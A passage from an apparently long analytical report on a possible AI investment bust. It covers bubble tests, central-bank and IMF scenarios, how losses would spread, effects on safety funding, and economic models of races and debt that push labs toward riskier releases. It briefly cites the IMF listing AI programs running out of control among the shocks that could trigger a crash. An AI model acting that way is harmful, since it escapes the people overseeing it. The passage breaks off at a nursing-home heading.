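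Tests that use only prices have the same problem. The Phillips-Shi-Yu test needs no estimate of earnings, but it assumes that fair value follows a random walk. Chen and colleagues simulate what happens when it doesn't, and their version of the test replaces that assumption with another about patents, productivity and investment. Greenwood and colleagues predict crashes without a model of fair value, but they acknowledge that a crash might follow a run-up because investors reasonably raised their valuations on good news and were later disappointed. In Pástor and Veronesi's model, rational investors can also produce a boom and a crash.

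Wang and Chen treat a gap between price and estimated value as stronger evidence of a bubble if it keeps growing while prices accelerate, investors are unusually optimistic and revenue is weak. They also judge each part of the industry separately. As of May 2026, they thought revenue and high profit margins substantially supported the valuations of the largest listed suppliers. They saw more signs of a bubble in highly valued private AI labs, AI software companies with thin profits and speculative data-centre projects. Their paper mostly reviews other people's evidence, so this is a judgement about which parts of the industry need closer study. Some of the companies that worried them most had no daily share price to test.

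## How a bust would spread through the economy and the AI industry

A fall in AI share prices can hurt people who own no AI shares if it leads companies to build less, households to spend less or lenders to become more cautious. Several official bodies have tried to estimate the damage.

### Official scenarios

In July, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) set out a scenario in which investors lower their expectations of AI's productivity and profits, starting in the United States. American shares fall 45 percent over six quarters, corporate bond spreads rise by 3.5 percentage points and the dollar stays weak. These shocks lower British GDP by 2.2 percentage points. The Bank attributes about half of the loss to more expensive credit and 36 percent to lower share prices.

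AI companies make up about half of the S&P 500 by value, up from a quarter in 2022. If AI shares lost 70 percent and the rest lost 20 percent, the index would fall 45 percent. The Bank's scenario is therefore a crash across most of the market, triggered by AI.

In October, the International Monetary Fund included three AI scenarios in its *World Economic Outlook* (2026). 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), relaying *The Wall Street Journal*, describes them. In the best, AI raises productivity and inflation stays under control. In the second, AI works but chipmakers can't keep up with demand, so inflation and interest rates rise for a while. In the worst, AI or its profits disappoint and investors lose confidence. American investment drops, Asian exports suffer and share prices plunge.

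Reports differ on the losses in the worst case. 中财网's *IMF预警AI泡沫破裂风险 全球增长前景蒙上阴影* (2026) says the level of world GDP would be 1.1 percent lower by 2028 and American output 1.8 percent lower, while 凤凰网 says world growth in the single year 2028 would be up to 1.3 percentage points lower. Since the IMF expects the world economy to grow 3.4 percent in 2027, a loss of this size would mean slow growth for the world, though some countries could have recessions. The IMF does not present this scenario as a forecast or say which of its three scenarios is most likely.

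| Scenario | Assumed shock | Main channels | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England, July 2026 | US shares down 45%, corporate spreads up 3.5 points, weaker dollar | Credit costs, share prices | UK GDP down 2.2 points |
| IMF, October 2026 | AI or its profits disappoint, and investment and shares fall | Investment, household wealth, trade | World GDP down 1.1% and US output down 1.8% by 2028 |
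| BIS annual report, 2026 | AI productivity 50% lower | Broken partnerships, forced asset sales | AI sector's surplus can fall below zero |

Central banks' warnings in November were more general. The Bank of England's next *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and says it is making stress more likely to spread between areas. Its overall summary describes this risk without estimating the losses. The ECB's downside case is also descriptive. *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that if earnings disappoint, the ECB expects the full debt for the AI build-out to appear gradually on companies' balance sheets and their credit ratings to worsen.

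### Less construction

A hyperscaler can cut its orders sharply while its data centres are busy and it is paying all its bills. Suppose it buys 300,000 GPUs a year, 100,000 to replace old ones and 200,000 to keep up with growing demand. If it then adds only 100,000 a year, its orders fall by a third even though it is still expanding.

When a hyperscaler cuts spending on data centres, its suppliers lose that revenue immediately. For example, a company might sell $10 billion of cooling equipment a year to hyperscalers, spend $5 billion on factories, salaries and other fixed costs and $3 billion on materials, and make a profit of $2 billion. If orders drop by a third, revenue falls to $6.7 billion and material costs to $2 billion, so the company loses $0.3 billion. It lays off workers and cancels its own expansion, although nobody has missed a payment. The BIS network model traces losses from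 a firm that fails, but these losses can spread without any firm failing. The Bank of England points out that the whole AI supply chain depends on the investment decisions of five hyperscalers, so many suppliers could lose orders at the same time.

A cut in data-centre spending would directly reduce American GDP by less than the headline figures suggest, because some of the money is spent abroad and much of the equipment is imported. If the four biggest spenders cut their spending by a third from $740 billion, the top of their 2026 guidance, they would spend about $247 billion less, equal to about 0.8% of America's $32 trillion GDP. About two-thirds of the spending goes on equipment. The table is based on the assumptions that a quarter of the spending is outside the United States, and that imports account for three-quarters of the cost of equipment and a tenth of the cost of everything else.

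| Step | Cut in spending | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| One-third of $740bn | $247bn | 0.8% |
| After removing spending outside the US | $185bn | 0.6% |
| After removing imports | $86bn | 0.3% |

The effect could be smaller still, because companies would probably finish buildings they had started and cut equipment first. If the whole cut fell on equipment, American production would fall by only $46 billion. On the other hand, the price of an imported server includes profits that American chip designers such as Nvidia earn, and GDP should count some of those. The effect also depends on what the four companies would otherwise have spent. If they spent $493 billion in 2027 instead of the $1 trillion Fitzgerald expects, American production would be about $180 billion lower, or a little over half a percent of GDP.

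That is less than a third of the American loss in the IMF's scenario. Unless the IMF assumes a much deeper cut in investment, most of that loss must come through other channels.

Imports reduce the American loss but not the world's, because every American import is another country's export. The full $247 billion is about 0.2 percent of world GDP, and a few countries would bear much of it. The United States and China account for more than three-quarters of net demand for imported chips and other AI equipment (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). The IMF raised its growth forecasts especially for countries that supply this hardware, including South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand (Lawder, 2026, *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*). South Korea has a lot to lose, because its exports in September were more than 80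 percent higher than a year earlier.

### Lower household wealth

People tend to spend less when their shares lose value. Economists' estimates vary, but a common range is 2 to 4 cents less spending a year for each dollar lost. If American households lost $10 trillion and cut their spending by 3 cents for each dollar, they would spend $300 billion less a year, or 0.9 percent of GDP. That is about three times the direct loss from construction shown in the table.

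By the same rule, the $4.2 trillion in market value that companies supplying the AI boom lost between June and mid-November would reduce yearly spending by only $126 billion, even if American households had owned all of the shares. The real figure is probably lower, because foreigners own some of the shares and many of the gains were too recent for people to have started spending them. Rich households also own most shares, and they usually cut back less for each dollar they lose. *AI and the global economy* (2026), a July BIS bulletin, notes that wealth effects differ between countries. Households with few shares are more likely to feel a bust through their jobs.

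### Losses at funds, insurers and pension schemes

Investment funds can make a fall in share prices worse. Politis' *ECB Economists Say AI Stock Market Correction Is Likely* explains that when investors withdraw money during a crash, fund managers may have to sell shares to pay them. The sales push prices down further, which leads more investors to withdraw.

Borrowing makes forced sales larger. Suppose a fund has $100 from investors, borrows another $100 and promises to keep its holdings at twice its investors' money. If its shares fall 5 percent in a day, they are worth $190 and its investors' money is down to $90. The fund must then sell $10 of shares to bring its holdings down to $180. Exchange-traded funds that borrow in this way hold about $200 billion of shares in the United States, according to the Bank of England. If they all used this much leverage, a 5 percent fall could force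 them to sell roughly $10 billion of shares in one day. Their holdings are small next to the $15 trillion in ordinary exchange-traded share funds. Hedge funds may matter more, since the amount they borrow from banks to buy shares has grown by around 40 percent in a year.

Insurers and pension schemes hold many of the same shares. Pension schemes can usually wait for prices to recover, because most savers can't withdraw their pensions overnight. If prices don't recover, members bear the loss through smaller pensions or higher contributions.

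Banks have less direct exposure, but the foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) says losses could reach them through their links with other financial firms. If a bank lends a fund $80 against $100 of AI loans, and those AI loans turn out to be worth $70, the fund loses its $20 and the bank may lose $10. The bank would record this as a loan to an investment fund, which makes its total exposure to AI harder to calculate.

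### Tighter credit for unrelated borrowers

Lenders who lose money on AI may charge all borrowers more. In the Bank of England's scenario, spreads rise by 3.5 percentage points. A food company that refinanced £100 million of debt just after that rise would pay £3.5 million more a year in interest. If its annual profit had been £5 million, it would lose most of that and might put off building a new factory. This channel accounts for half of the British loss in the scenario.

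There is little sign so far that borrowing by hyperscalers is straining the wider bond market. In a letter to members of the European Parliament on 6 November, the ECB's president, Lagarde (2026), wrote that their bond sales had had "only small and temporary effects" on similar corporate bonds and no significant effect on government bond yields. By December, spreads had jumped for neoclouds but hardly moved for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. However, Lagarde's evidence covers competition for money while investors are eager to lend, so it is little help in predicting how they would behave after large losses.

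According to *IMF呼吁采取行动防范三大金融稳定风险* (耿 and 刘, 2026), the IMF thinks a fall in AI asset prices could threaten financial stability if weaknesses in financial markets amplified it enough to damage the supply of credit, but would not necessarily do so by itself.

### Reasons to expect limited damage

The biggest spenders make large profits, and spending less would help them pay their debts. The one-third cut would leave the four companies with $247 billion more cash a year, before any penalties for breaking contracts. The cut would hurt suppliers but make most hyperscalers' bonds safer. A neocloud would get much less relief from cutting its spending, because it would still have to repay loans on chips it already owns.

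British banks also look able to cope. The Bank of England says they have passed stress tests with economic damage at least as bad as in its AI scenario, and that a fall in share prices alone would be unlikely to threaten British financial stability directly. But in that scenario, markets for British and American government bonds keep working normally. If hedge funds had to sell government bonds to cover losses on AI shares, those markets might seize up and the damage could be greater.

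In January, *Financing the AI boom* judged the risks moderate, but borrowing has grown a lot since then. The five hyperscalers accounted for 3 percent of outstanding investment-grade dollar debt at the end of 2025, but issued over 15 percent of the new debt sold between January and early May. AI companies issued 41 percent of new high-yield bonds in the United States in the first half of 2026, excluding refinancing. By October, AI debt issued during the year had reached about $450 billion, according to *‘Not everybody always wins’* (Dina, 2026).

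Companies have also made commitments that don't count as debt. Lichtenberg reports that the ECB found over $4 trillion of these off-balance-sheet commitments at eight companies, and that the US Federal Reserve counted more than $3 trillion at seven. The two groups of companies overlap, so the figures shouldn't be added together. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) describes an IMF review of 14 circular deals since 2023. In these deals, companies received about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt, and in exchange promised others $1.4 trillion in future revenue.

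Total AI debt of about $1 trillion could be enough to cause a crisis, since American subprime mortgages came to only about $1.3 trillion in 2007. Much of the damage in 2008 came from who held the losses and how those institutions funded themselves. In December 2007, Citigroup had to take $49 billion of assets from separate investment vehicles onto its own balance sheet because lenders had stopped renewing the short-term loans that such vehicles relied on heavily. Long-dated debt such as Hyperion's bonds is more likely to cause a slow series of losses than a sudden run.

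Governments and central banks might have less room to respond to a bust than they had in 2008. The IMF expects world inflation of 4.7 percent in 2026, partly because of high oil prices, and central banks worried about inflation would be slower to cut interest rates. Many governments already have large debts. The judgement that risks are moderate still looks reasonable for large banks, but too mild for neoclouds and the funds that lend to them.

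### Cheaper computing, mergers and delayed models

The effects of a bust on AI itself are mostly conjecture, because no AI industry of this size has gone through one. The best evidence concerns the price of computing. The price of carrying data collapsed after the telecoms bust, and rental prices for H100 chips fell steeply between 2023 and late 2025 even without a bust.

Cheaper computing could offset some of the lost money. A lab that cut its training budget from $10 billion to $6 billion while the price of computing halved could buy 20 percent more computing than before. Labs with long-term computing commitments, such as Anthropic, would gain much less, so a bust might help newcomers more than today's leaders. Universities and independent safety researchers could afford larger experiments, but people who wanted to misuse AI could also afford more computing.

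A lab that depends on investors would have a harder time. If OpenAI could raise no more money and its revenue stayed the same, it would have to cut its adjusted costs by more than half. Most of the cuts would probably come from research and training, because it needs inference to serve its customers. Its next model might come later or be smaller. It might also rush to release a nearly finished model to bring in revenue.

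Struggling companies would probably merge with stronger ones or sell their assets cheaply, as many telecoms companies did. Profitable hyperscalers would be the obvious buyers of chips and labs, though competition authorities could stop them. A bust could also slow AI progress generally. The market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987, and funding for AI research stayed low for years. That is weak evidence about a bust today, because AI companies have far more paying customers now.

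### Safety staff and safety funding

Companies looking for savings may cut safety staff. In March 2023, during a round of 10,000 job cuts, Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team but kept a separate office that set the rules for responsible AI. The team had helped product designers apply the company's responsible AI principles. The layoffs happened during a boom, when Microsoft was investing billions of dollars in OpenAI. One case can't show whether companies cut safety staff more readily than other staff.

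Dismissing safety researchers would save a lab little in salaries. If a lab employed 300 of them at $1 million a year each (both figures are invented), dismissing them all would save $300 million a year, less than half a percent of OpenAI's adjusted costs. The computing they use and the time that testing takes could cost much more. A lab short of money might therefore keep its safety team but give it fewer chips and less time.

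Outside funding is also at risk when it depends on one company's shares. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, so did the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund that had supported AI safety among other causes. Its staff resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. FTX's failure involved fraud, but falling markets can also reduce giving without any fraud. Earlier that year Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, cut a planned allocation to global health charities from $500 million to $350 million after markets fell.

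Donations from people at AI companies could create the same problem on a larger scale. Anthropic recorded $2.0 billion of charges in one quarter for matching employees' gifts, which suggests how large these donations may become, although nobody knows how much will go to safety research. If a fund holds $5 billion of Anthropic shares and gives away a tenth of its value each year, a 60 percent fall in the shares would reduce its yearly grants from $500 million to $200 million, perhaps just as labs are cutting their own research. The fund could avoid most of this drop by selling its shares early and spreading the money across other investments.

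A safety failure could also cause the bust. 凤凰网 reports that the IMF lists AI programs running out of control and a devastating AI-enabled cyberattack among the events that could destroy investors' confidence. Investors who took this risk seriously would have a financial reason to want careful testing, even if it delayed a release.

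## Models of how money and rivalry affect safety

Models of AI races are mostly about how rivals affect a company's safety decisions. Older work in economics covers debt and companies that are too poor to pay for the harm they cause.

### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so a weaker team can win by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

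A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. The team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, and considers losing as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning in a rival's place is worth s·e, because the AI works with probability s and the team then gains e. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/n. It stops cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

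s·e/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous because each team has a smaller chance of winning, and so has less to lose by making its own AI riskier. A high µ makes the race safer because skill then matters more than cutting corners. The table gives the chance of disaster when e is 1, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| What each team knows | µ = 2, two teams | µ = 2, five teams | µ = 10, two teams | µ = 10, five teams |
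|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

In this model, knowing about capability raises the danger, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to cut corners. If teams know only their own capability and µ is 10, only weak teams take risks. With five teams the winner is rarely weak, so adding teams lowers the danger. If everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts more corners when its lead over the second team is smaller, and leads shrink as more teams join.

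Teams that know every team's capability are sometimes safer than teams that know only their own. With two teams and both e and µ at 0.5, the risk is 78 percent when teams know only their own capability, 67 percent when they know everyone's, and 50 percent when they know no one's, including their own.

### Races in which firms can respond

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose once and cannot react to one another. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a steady pace. Once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of that research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible.

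Suppose both firms' profits grow 10 percent a year if they race and 5 percent if they keep to the pace of safety research. If racing carries a constant disaster risk of less than 5 percent a year, both earn more by racing. Above 5 percent, both would earn more by slowing down, but each may be tempted to pull ahead and take the other's customers. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms race if the risk is low and slow down if it is high. At risk levels in between, either outcome is stable, so a firm's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could similarly lead two countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

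Secrecy makes restraint harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, a team can use knowledge of a rival only to adjust how much risk it takes itself. When firms can respond to each other, they can also use that knowledge to punish a rival that speeds up. AI labs release models repeatedly, which gives them chances to respond, so the case for openness is probably stronger than the 2013 model suggests.

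Safety also depends on how capable and hostile the weaker competitor is. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 paper on races between states, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found that a weak or only moderately hostile laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. But a very hostile laggard that is nearly as capable as the leader will take the risk to get ahead, and the shared risk falls if that laggard catches up.

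They also found that making a technology safer can backfire. Suppose a lab would hold back a model with a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster but release one with a 10 percent chance. If researchers halve the danger from 20 to 10 percent, the lab releases the model, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 10 percent. Further improvements do reduce the risk, because the lab would release the model anyway.

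### More money and more labs

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, more money per firm always speeds up the race. If there are few firms, it can also make the race safer because developers can spend more on both safety and capability, as UChicago News explains in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. Above a critical number of firms, more money makes a catastrophe more likely.

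Above that number, firms also race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Suppose winning is worth 20 if no disaster follows, every firm loses 300 in a disaster, and the winner has a 10 percent chance of causing one. The winner then expects −12 (0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 300). But a firm that lets a rival win expects −30, because it would still suffer the loss from a disaster. If two equal firms race, each expects −21, so neither wants to drop out alone. Yet neither would have started the race alone, and both would be better off if nobody raced.

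*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a similar race. Three labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates AI engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If the labs instead followed a common rule chosen to maximise their combined payoff, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be 6 percent.

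In Gan's model, labs go faster than they would under the common rule because each hopes to win a commercial prize by arriving early and ignores the danger to its rivals.

| Case | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 75% |
| Three labs, each counting the full danger of its own research | 33% |
| Three labs, no prize for arriving early | 12% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 6% |
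| Two labs racing | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 81% |

These figures are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, then set the strength of the prize so that three labs would race at that speed. The model therefore can't show that real labs are racing. Customer income also doesn't affect the labs' choices in the model, so it is little help in understanding a lab that needs revenue to pay this year's bills.

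### What debt adds

Debt can make early release attractive even to a company with no rivals. Suppose a company can release a model now, which pays $100 million with probability 0.7 and otherwise nothing, or finish testing first and earn $80 million for certain. Without debt, waiting is worth more, because early release earns only $70 million on average. If the company owes $60 million, the lenders are paid first and the owners keep what is left, which averages $28 million with early release and is $20 million with waiting.

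| Average result | Release now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Owners with no debt | $70m | $80m |
| Owners who owe $60m | $28m | $20m |
| Their lenders | $42m | $60m |
| Society, if a failed release also costs outsiders $200m | $10m | $80m |

The owners would wait if they had no debt. With $60 million of debt, they release the model, because they keep $40 million if it succeeds and the lenders bear most of the loss if it fails. For a debt of D million dollars, the owners' expected payoff in millions is 0.7(100 − D) if they release and 80 − D if they wait, so they do better by releasing once D is above about 33.

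Michael Jensen and William Meckling analysed this conflict between owners and lenders in 1976 and pointed out that lenders can anticipate it. Lenders who expect an early release will pay only $42 million for a promise of $60 million (ignoring interest), which leaves the owners with $70 million in all. If the owners could bind themselves to wait, they would get $60 million from the lenders and keep another $20 million later, for a total of $80 million. Owners therefore have a reason to accept loan terms that limit the risks they can take.

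Such terms protect the lenders, and any protection for the public may be incidental. In this example, lenders want the company to finish testing. If testing would run past the loan's due date, they might prefer an early release that brings in some cash. Neither the lenders nor the company counts the $200 million of harm to outsiders unless a court can make the company pay, and after a failed release the company has nothing left to pay with.

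The example fits AI companies only loosely. Neoclouds and special purpose vehicles borrow heavily, but they don't decide when a model is ready. Alphabet and Meta do make that decision, but their debts are small relative to their market value, so their shareholders would bear nearly all of a loss. For a lab with large spending commitments, such as Anthropic, computing contracts may matter more than loans. If the $60 million in the example were a computing bill that the company owed whether or not the model succeeded, its owners would make the same choice.

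### Damages a company cannot pay

Steven Shavell showed in 1986 that companies may take too little care if they lack the money to compensate their victims. This can happen even when a company has no debt. Suppose the model now has a 90 percent chance of success, so releasing it pays $90 million on average and waiting still pays $80 million. Releasing it also does $20 million of harm to outsiders on average, so society would gain more from waiting.

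If the company has $200 million of other assets, a court can make it pay the full damages. It expects to pay $20 million on average, and waits. With other assets of only $50 million, it expects to pay $5 million and releases. Lawyers call a company that can't pay its victims in full "judgment-proof". Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that this matters for companies with large assets only when the damage is catastrophic. (Trout works for a company that insures AI.)

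Owners can also lose a company's future profits if it goes bankrupt, which gives them a reason to be careful. The company with a debt of $60 million might, for example, expect to earn another $50 million later if it survives. Waiting would then be worth $70 million to the owners and releasing would be worth $63 million (0.7 × $90 million), so they would wait. But if the company had only an 80 percent chance of surviving the delay, waiting would be worth $56 million (0.8 × $70 million) and they would release.

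Trout describes a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric that shows the same pattern. When low profits are the main threat to a company's survival, it takes less care than you would expect from its inability to pay damages alone. When damages are the main threat, it may take more care than a company with no risk of bankruptcy. A profitable lab that fears a ruinous lawsuit may therefore be very careful, while a lab running out of cash may cut corners despite facing the same lawsuit.

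### Customers and reputation

Customers can reward safety even without court action. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, uses the example of travel agencies whose chatbot might give travellers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Bad advice hurts the agencies, so they will pay more for a safer model. In Tsoy's model, competition generally leads these businesses to spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's profits.

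The company that supplies the model may still spend too little. Suppose $10 million of extra training would save its customers $15 million, but the company could raise its fees by only $7.5 million. It would lose $2.5 million, so it skips the training. Tsoy covers everyday faults and leaves out catastrophic risks. Customers have less reason to pay for protection against catastrophes, since most of the victims would be strangers.

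Labs also have a reason to protect their reputations, but Trout cites research in which reputation does less to keep products safe as the number of firms grows or their products become more alike. Labs share part of their reputation, so an accident at one can hurt the others. If an accident at one of five equal labs costs each of them $1 billion in lost business, the careless lab bears only a fifth of the total loss.

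*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes conditions in which competition pushes firms to deploy AI even at an expected loss, and argues that well-designed liability could deter them. Liability could work even if a company would not survive a catastrophe, because the same fault could also cause a smaller accident that the company would survive and have to pay for. This argument is weaker for a lab that has few assets or expects to go bankrupt anyway.

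### High entry costs

At $8.2 billion for one campus, few companies can afford to compete at the frontier. In most of these models, a race with fewer labs is safer. In Gan's scenario, going from three labs to two lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53 percent. Large labs can also spread the fixed cost of safety research over more revenue. A $1 billion programme takes 2.5 percent of the revenue of a lab with $40 billion. If four labs split that revenue equally and each ran its own $1 billion programme, it would take 10 percent of each lab's revenue.

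But high costs also leave the remaining labs with larger bills, which brings back the problem of debt. Expensive computing is therefore more likely to improve safety if labs pay for it from steady profits than if they must keep finding new lenders and investors. It would also do less for safety if a newcomer such as DeepSeek could compete cheaply.

### People playing race games

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played an AI race game online in pairs. Each player ran a company and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward one step, while Unsafe moved it one and a half steps. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, 2.4 rather than 1 if the rival chose Safe and 2 rather than 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe.

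The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them. A player who won or tied could then lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

In an average race of nine rounds, two players who always choose Safe expect 59 points each. If both always choose Unsafe, they expect 61 points each when the maximum risk is 10 percent but only 7 when it is 90 percent. People often chose Unsafe even at 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, and that those who disliked risk in a separate test would choose Unsafe less, but the data supported neither prediction.

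They then looked for other patterns. When a player was level with the rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe rather than Safe. When both had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered the odds by about a quarter, but this result was barely significant and held only if players' first choices were included. When the player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, being ahead slightly raised the estimated odds. The evidence that people copy a rival's risks is therefore better than the evidence that they take risks because they are behind.

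Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether competition made people less careful than they would have been alone. A player's risks couldn't harm anyone else, so the experiment didn't test the shared danger central to the race models. The players also had no debts, staff or customers. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) repeated the game with leading language models, which played more extreme strategies than people did.

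### Telling the explanations apart

Armstrong and colleagues, Fudenberg and Koh, and Gan all leave out lenders, and the debt example leaves out rivals. Together, debt and rivalry can change a decision that neither would change alone. Suppose the company in the debt example owes only $20 million. With no rival, its owners wait, because waiting is worth $60 million to them and releasing is worth $56 million. If a rival would take $5 million of business during the delay, waiting is worth only $55 million, so they release. Without the debt, they would wait even with the rival, because waiting would be worth $75 million and releasing $70 million.

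The models also treat each company as a single decision-maker that cares about its own payoff. Real labs have founders, boards, investors and staff, some of whom care a lot about harm to strangers. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to slow down if they counted some of society's losses as their own.

Records of how labs test their models could show which influences matter most.

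| Main influence | When labs would be most likely to cut testing |
|---|---|
| Rivalry | When a rival is about to release, even if they have plenty of cash |
| Debt and fixed bills | When cash is short or a payment is due, even with no rival close |
| Inability to pay damages | When they have few assets, and mainly in tests for catastrophic risks |
| Customers and reputation | When buyers would be unlikely to notice the fault |

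A lab that has fallen behind is often short of money too, which makes it hard to separate the effects of money and rivalry on safety. Researchers would need a case in which a lab's finances changed but its position in the race didn't, much as studies of airlines and care homes compare safety under different financial conditions. The tightening of credit in autumn 2026 may be such a case, because it made borrowing much more expensive for neoclouds but hardly affected Alphabet. If money affects safety decisions, we would expect labs that depend on outside finance to have cut their safety testing more than Google DeepMind did, after allowing for rivals' releases at the time.

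Records of which planned tests a lab skipped, and which models it released after a test had found a serious fault, would be more useful than the number of days it spent on testing. The number of days would be a poor measure because better tools can do the same tests faster.

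## Financial pressure and safety in other industries

Governments have counted plane crashes, workplace injuries and nursing home deaths for decades, so researchers can check whether companies that are short of money take less care. But money trouble and accidents can go together even when money trouble doesn't cause the accidents. Bad managers may both lose money and neglect safety, and a serious accident can ruin a company that was doing well.

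### Airlines

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each airline's accidents in a given year with its operating margin the year before (profit before interest and tax, as a share of revenue), so an accident could not have caused the low profit. She also allowed for flight length, the airline's experience, foreign airports, operations in Alaska and the general improvement in air safety.

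An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4 percent fewer accidents. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that is the difference between 3.42 and 3.17 accidents per million departures. For an airline with half a million departures a year, the lower margin would mean one extra accident every eight years.

The link became stronger when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years, which makes it hard to attribute the result to some airlines having better managers. But plane accidents are rare, and with about 980 in her sample, her basic estimate is compatible with anything from 14 percent fewer accidents to no change. The effect seemed strongest at smaller airlines, and profits made no clear difference at the largest. Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that regulators may watch them more closely.

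BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates* describes a later study by Madsen, which found a different pattern among 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. They were safest when their profits were either far above or far below target. This may be because a manager who has almost reached a target can get there by trimming maintenance, while one who is far below it can't. Rose's method fits a straight line, so it would miss this pattern.

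Airlines in financial trouble also give passengers worse service. *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?* (Phillips and Sertsios, 2013) examined lost baggage and late flights at American airlines, adjusting for the possibility that poor service had caused the financial trouble. Service got worse in financial distress, but was better in bankruptcy than in distress. This is consistent with cash pressure causing the decline, because American bankruptcy law lets a company suspend most debt payments while it reorganises. The evidence is limited, though, because few large airlines get into serious trouble in any decade and lost baggage is only loosely related to safety.

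### Injuries at work

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, used injury records from 2,251 American companies between 2002 and 2009. They compared each workplace with itself in other years, which removes lasting differences between workplaces such as steel mills and offices. When a company's debt rose by 22 percent of its assets, there were roughly 2.3 more injuries per 1,000 workers the following year, equal to 5.6 percent of the average rate of about 41. Past debt predicted injuries but future debt did not, so the injuries were probably not causing the borrowing.

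Debt could still rise for reasons that also make work more dangerous. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore studied three events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety. The table shows the estimated effect of a change in yearly cash flow equal to about 15 percent of a company's assets.

| Event | Companies affected | Change in injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary US tax cut on foreign profits, 2004 | Those with foreign profits gained cash | 8.7% fewer |
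| Credit freeze, 2007–08 | Those with a lot of debt falling due lost cash | 11.9% more |
| Oil price changes, 2002–09 | Oil companies had more cash for their other businesses when prices rose | 8.4% fewer |

Each test has a weakness. The oil test covers only 19 companies. In the credit-freeze test, injury rates at the two groups of workplaces were already moving differently before the freeze. The tax result lost statistical significance in one of two models when Cohn and Wardlaw compared workplaces only within the same industry. But all three tests link less cash to more injuries, and a different accident of timing or selection would have to explain each result. The evidence that a shortage of cash raises injuries is therefore fairly good, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

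Safety is easy to cut because its benefits come slowly and companies rarely track what they spend on it. Part of the cost is lost production. A lockout procedure, for example, bars workers from using a faulty machine until it is properly repaired, so a company that needs this month's revenue has a reason to restart the machine early.

Lenders may add to the pressure. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that injuries rose when lenders intervened after a company broke a loan covenant, a condition such as a limit on total debt. The lenders in the earlier debt example wanted the company to finish testing its model, but real lenders may push for lower costs, especially if the people who get hurt have no claim on the money that will repay the loan.

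### Nursing homes owned by private equity

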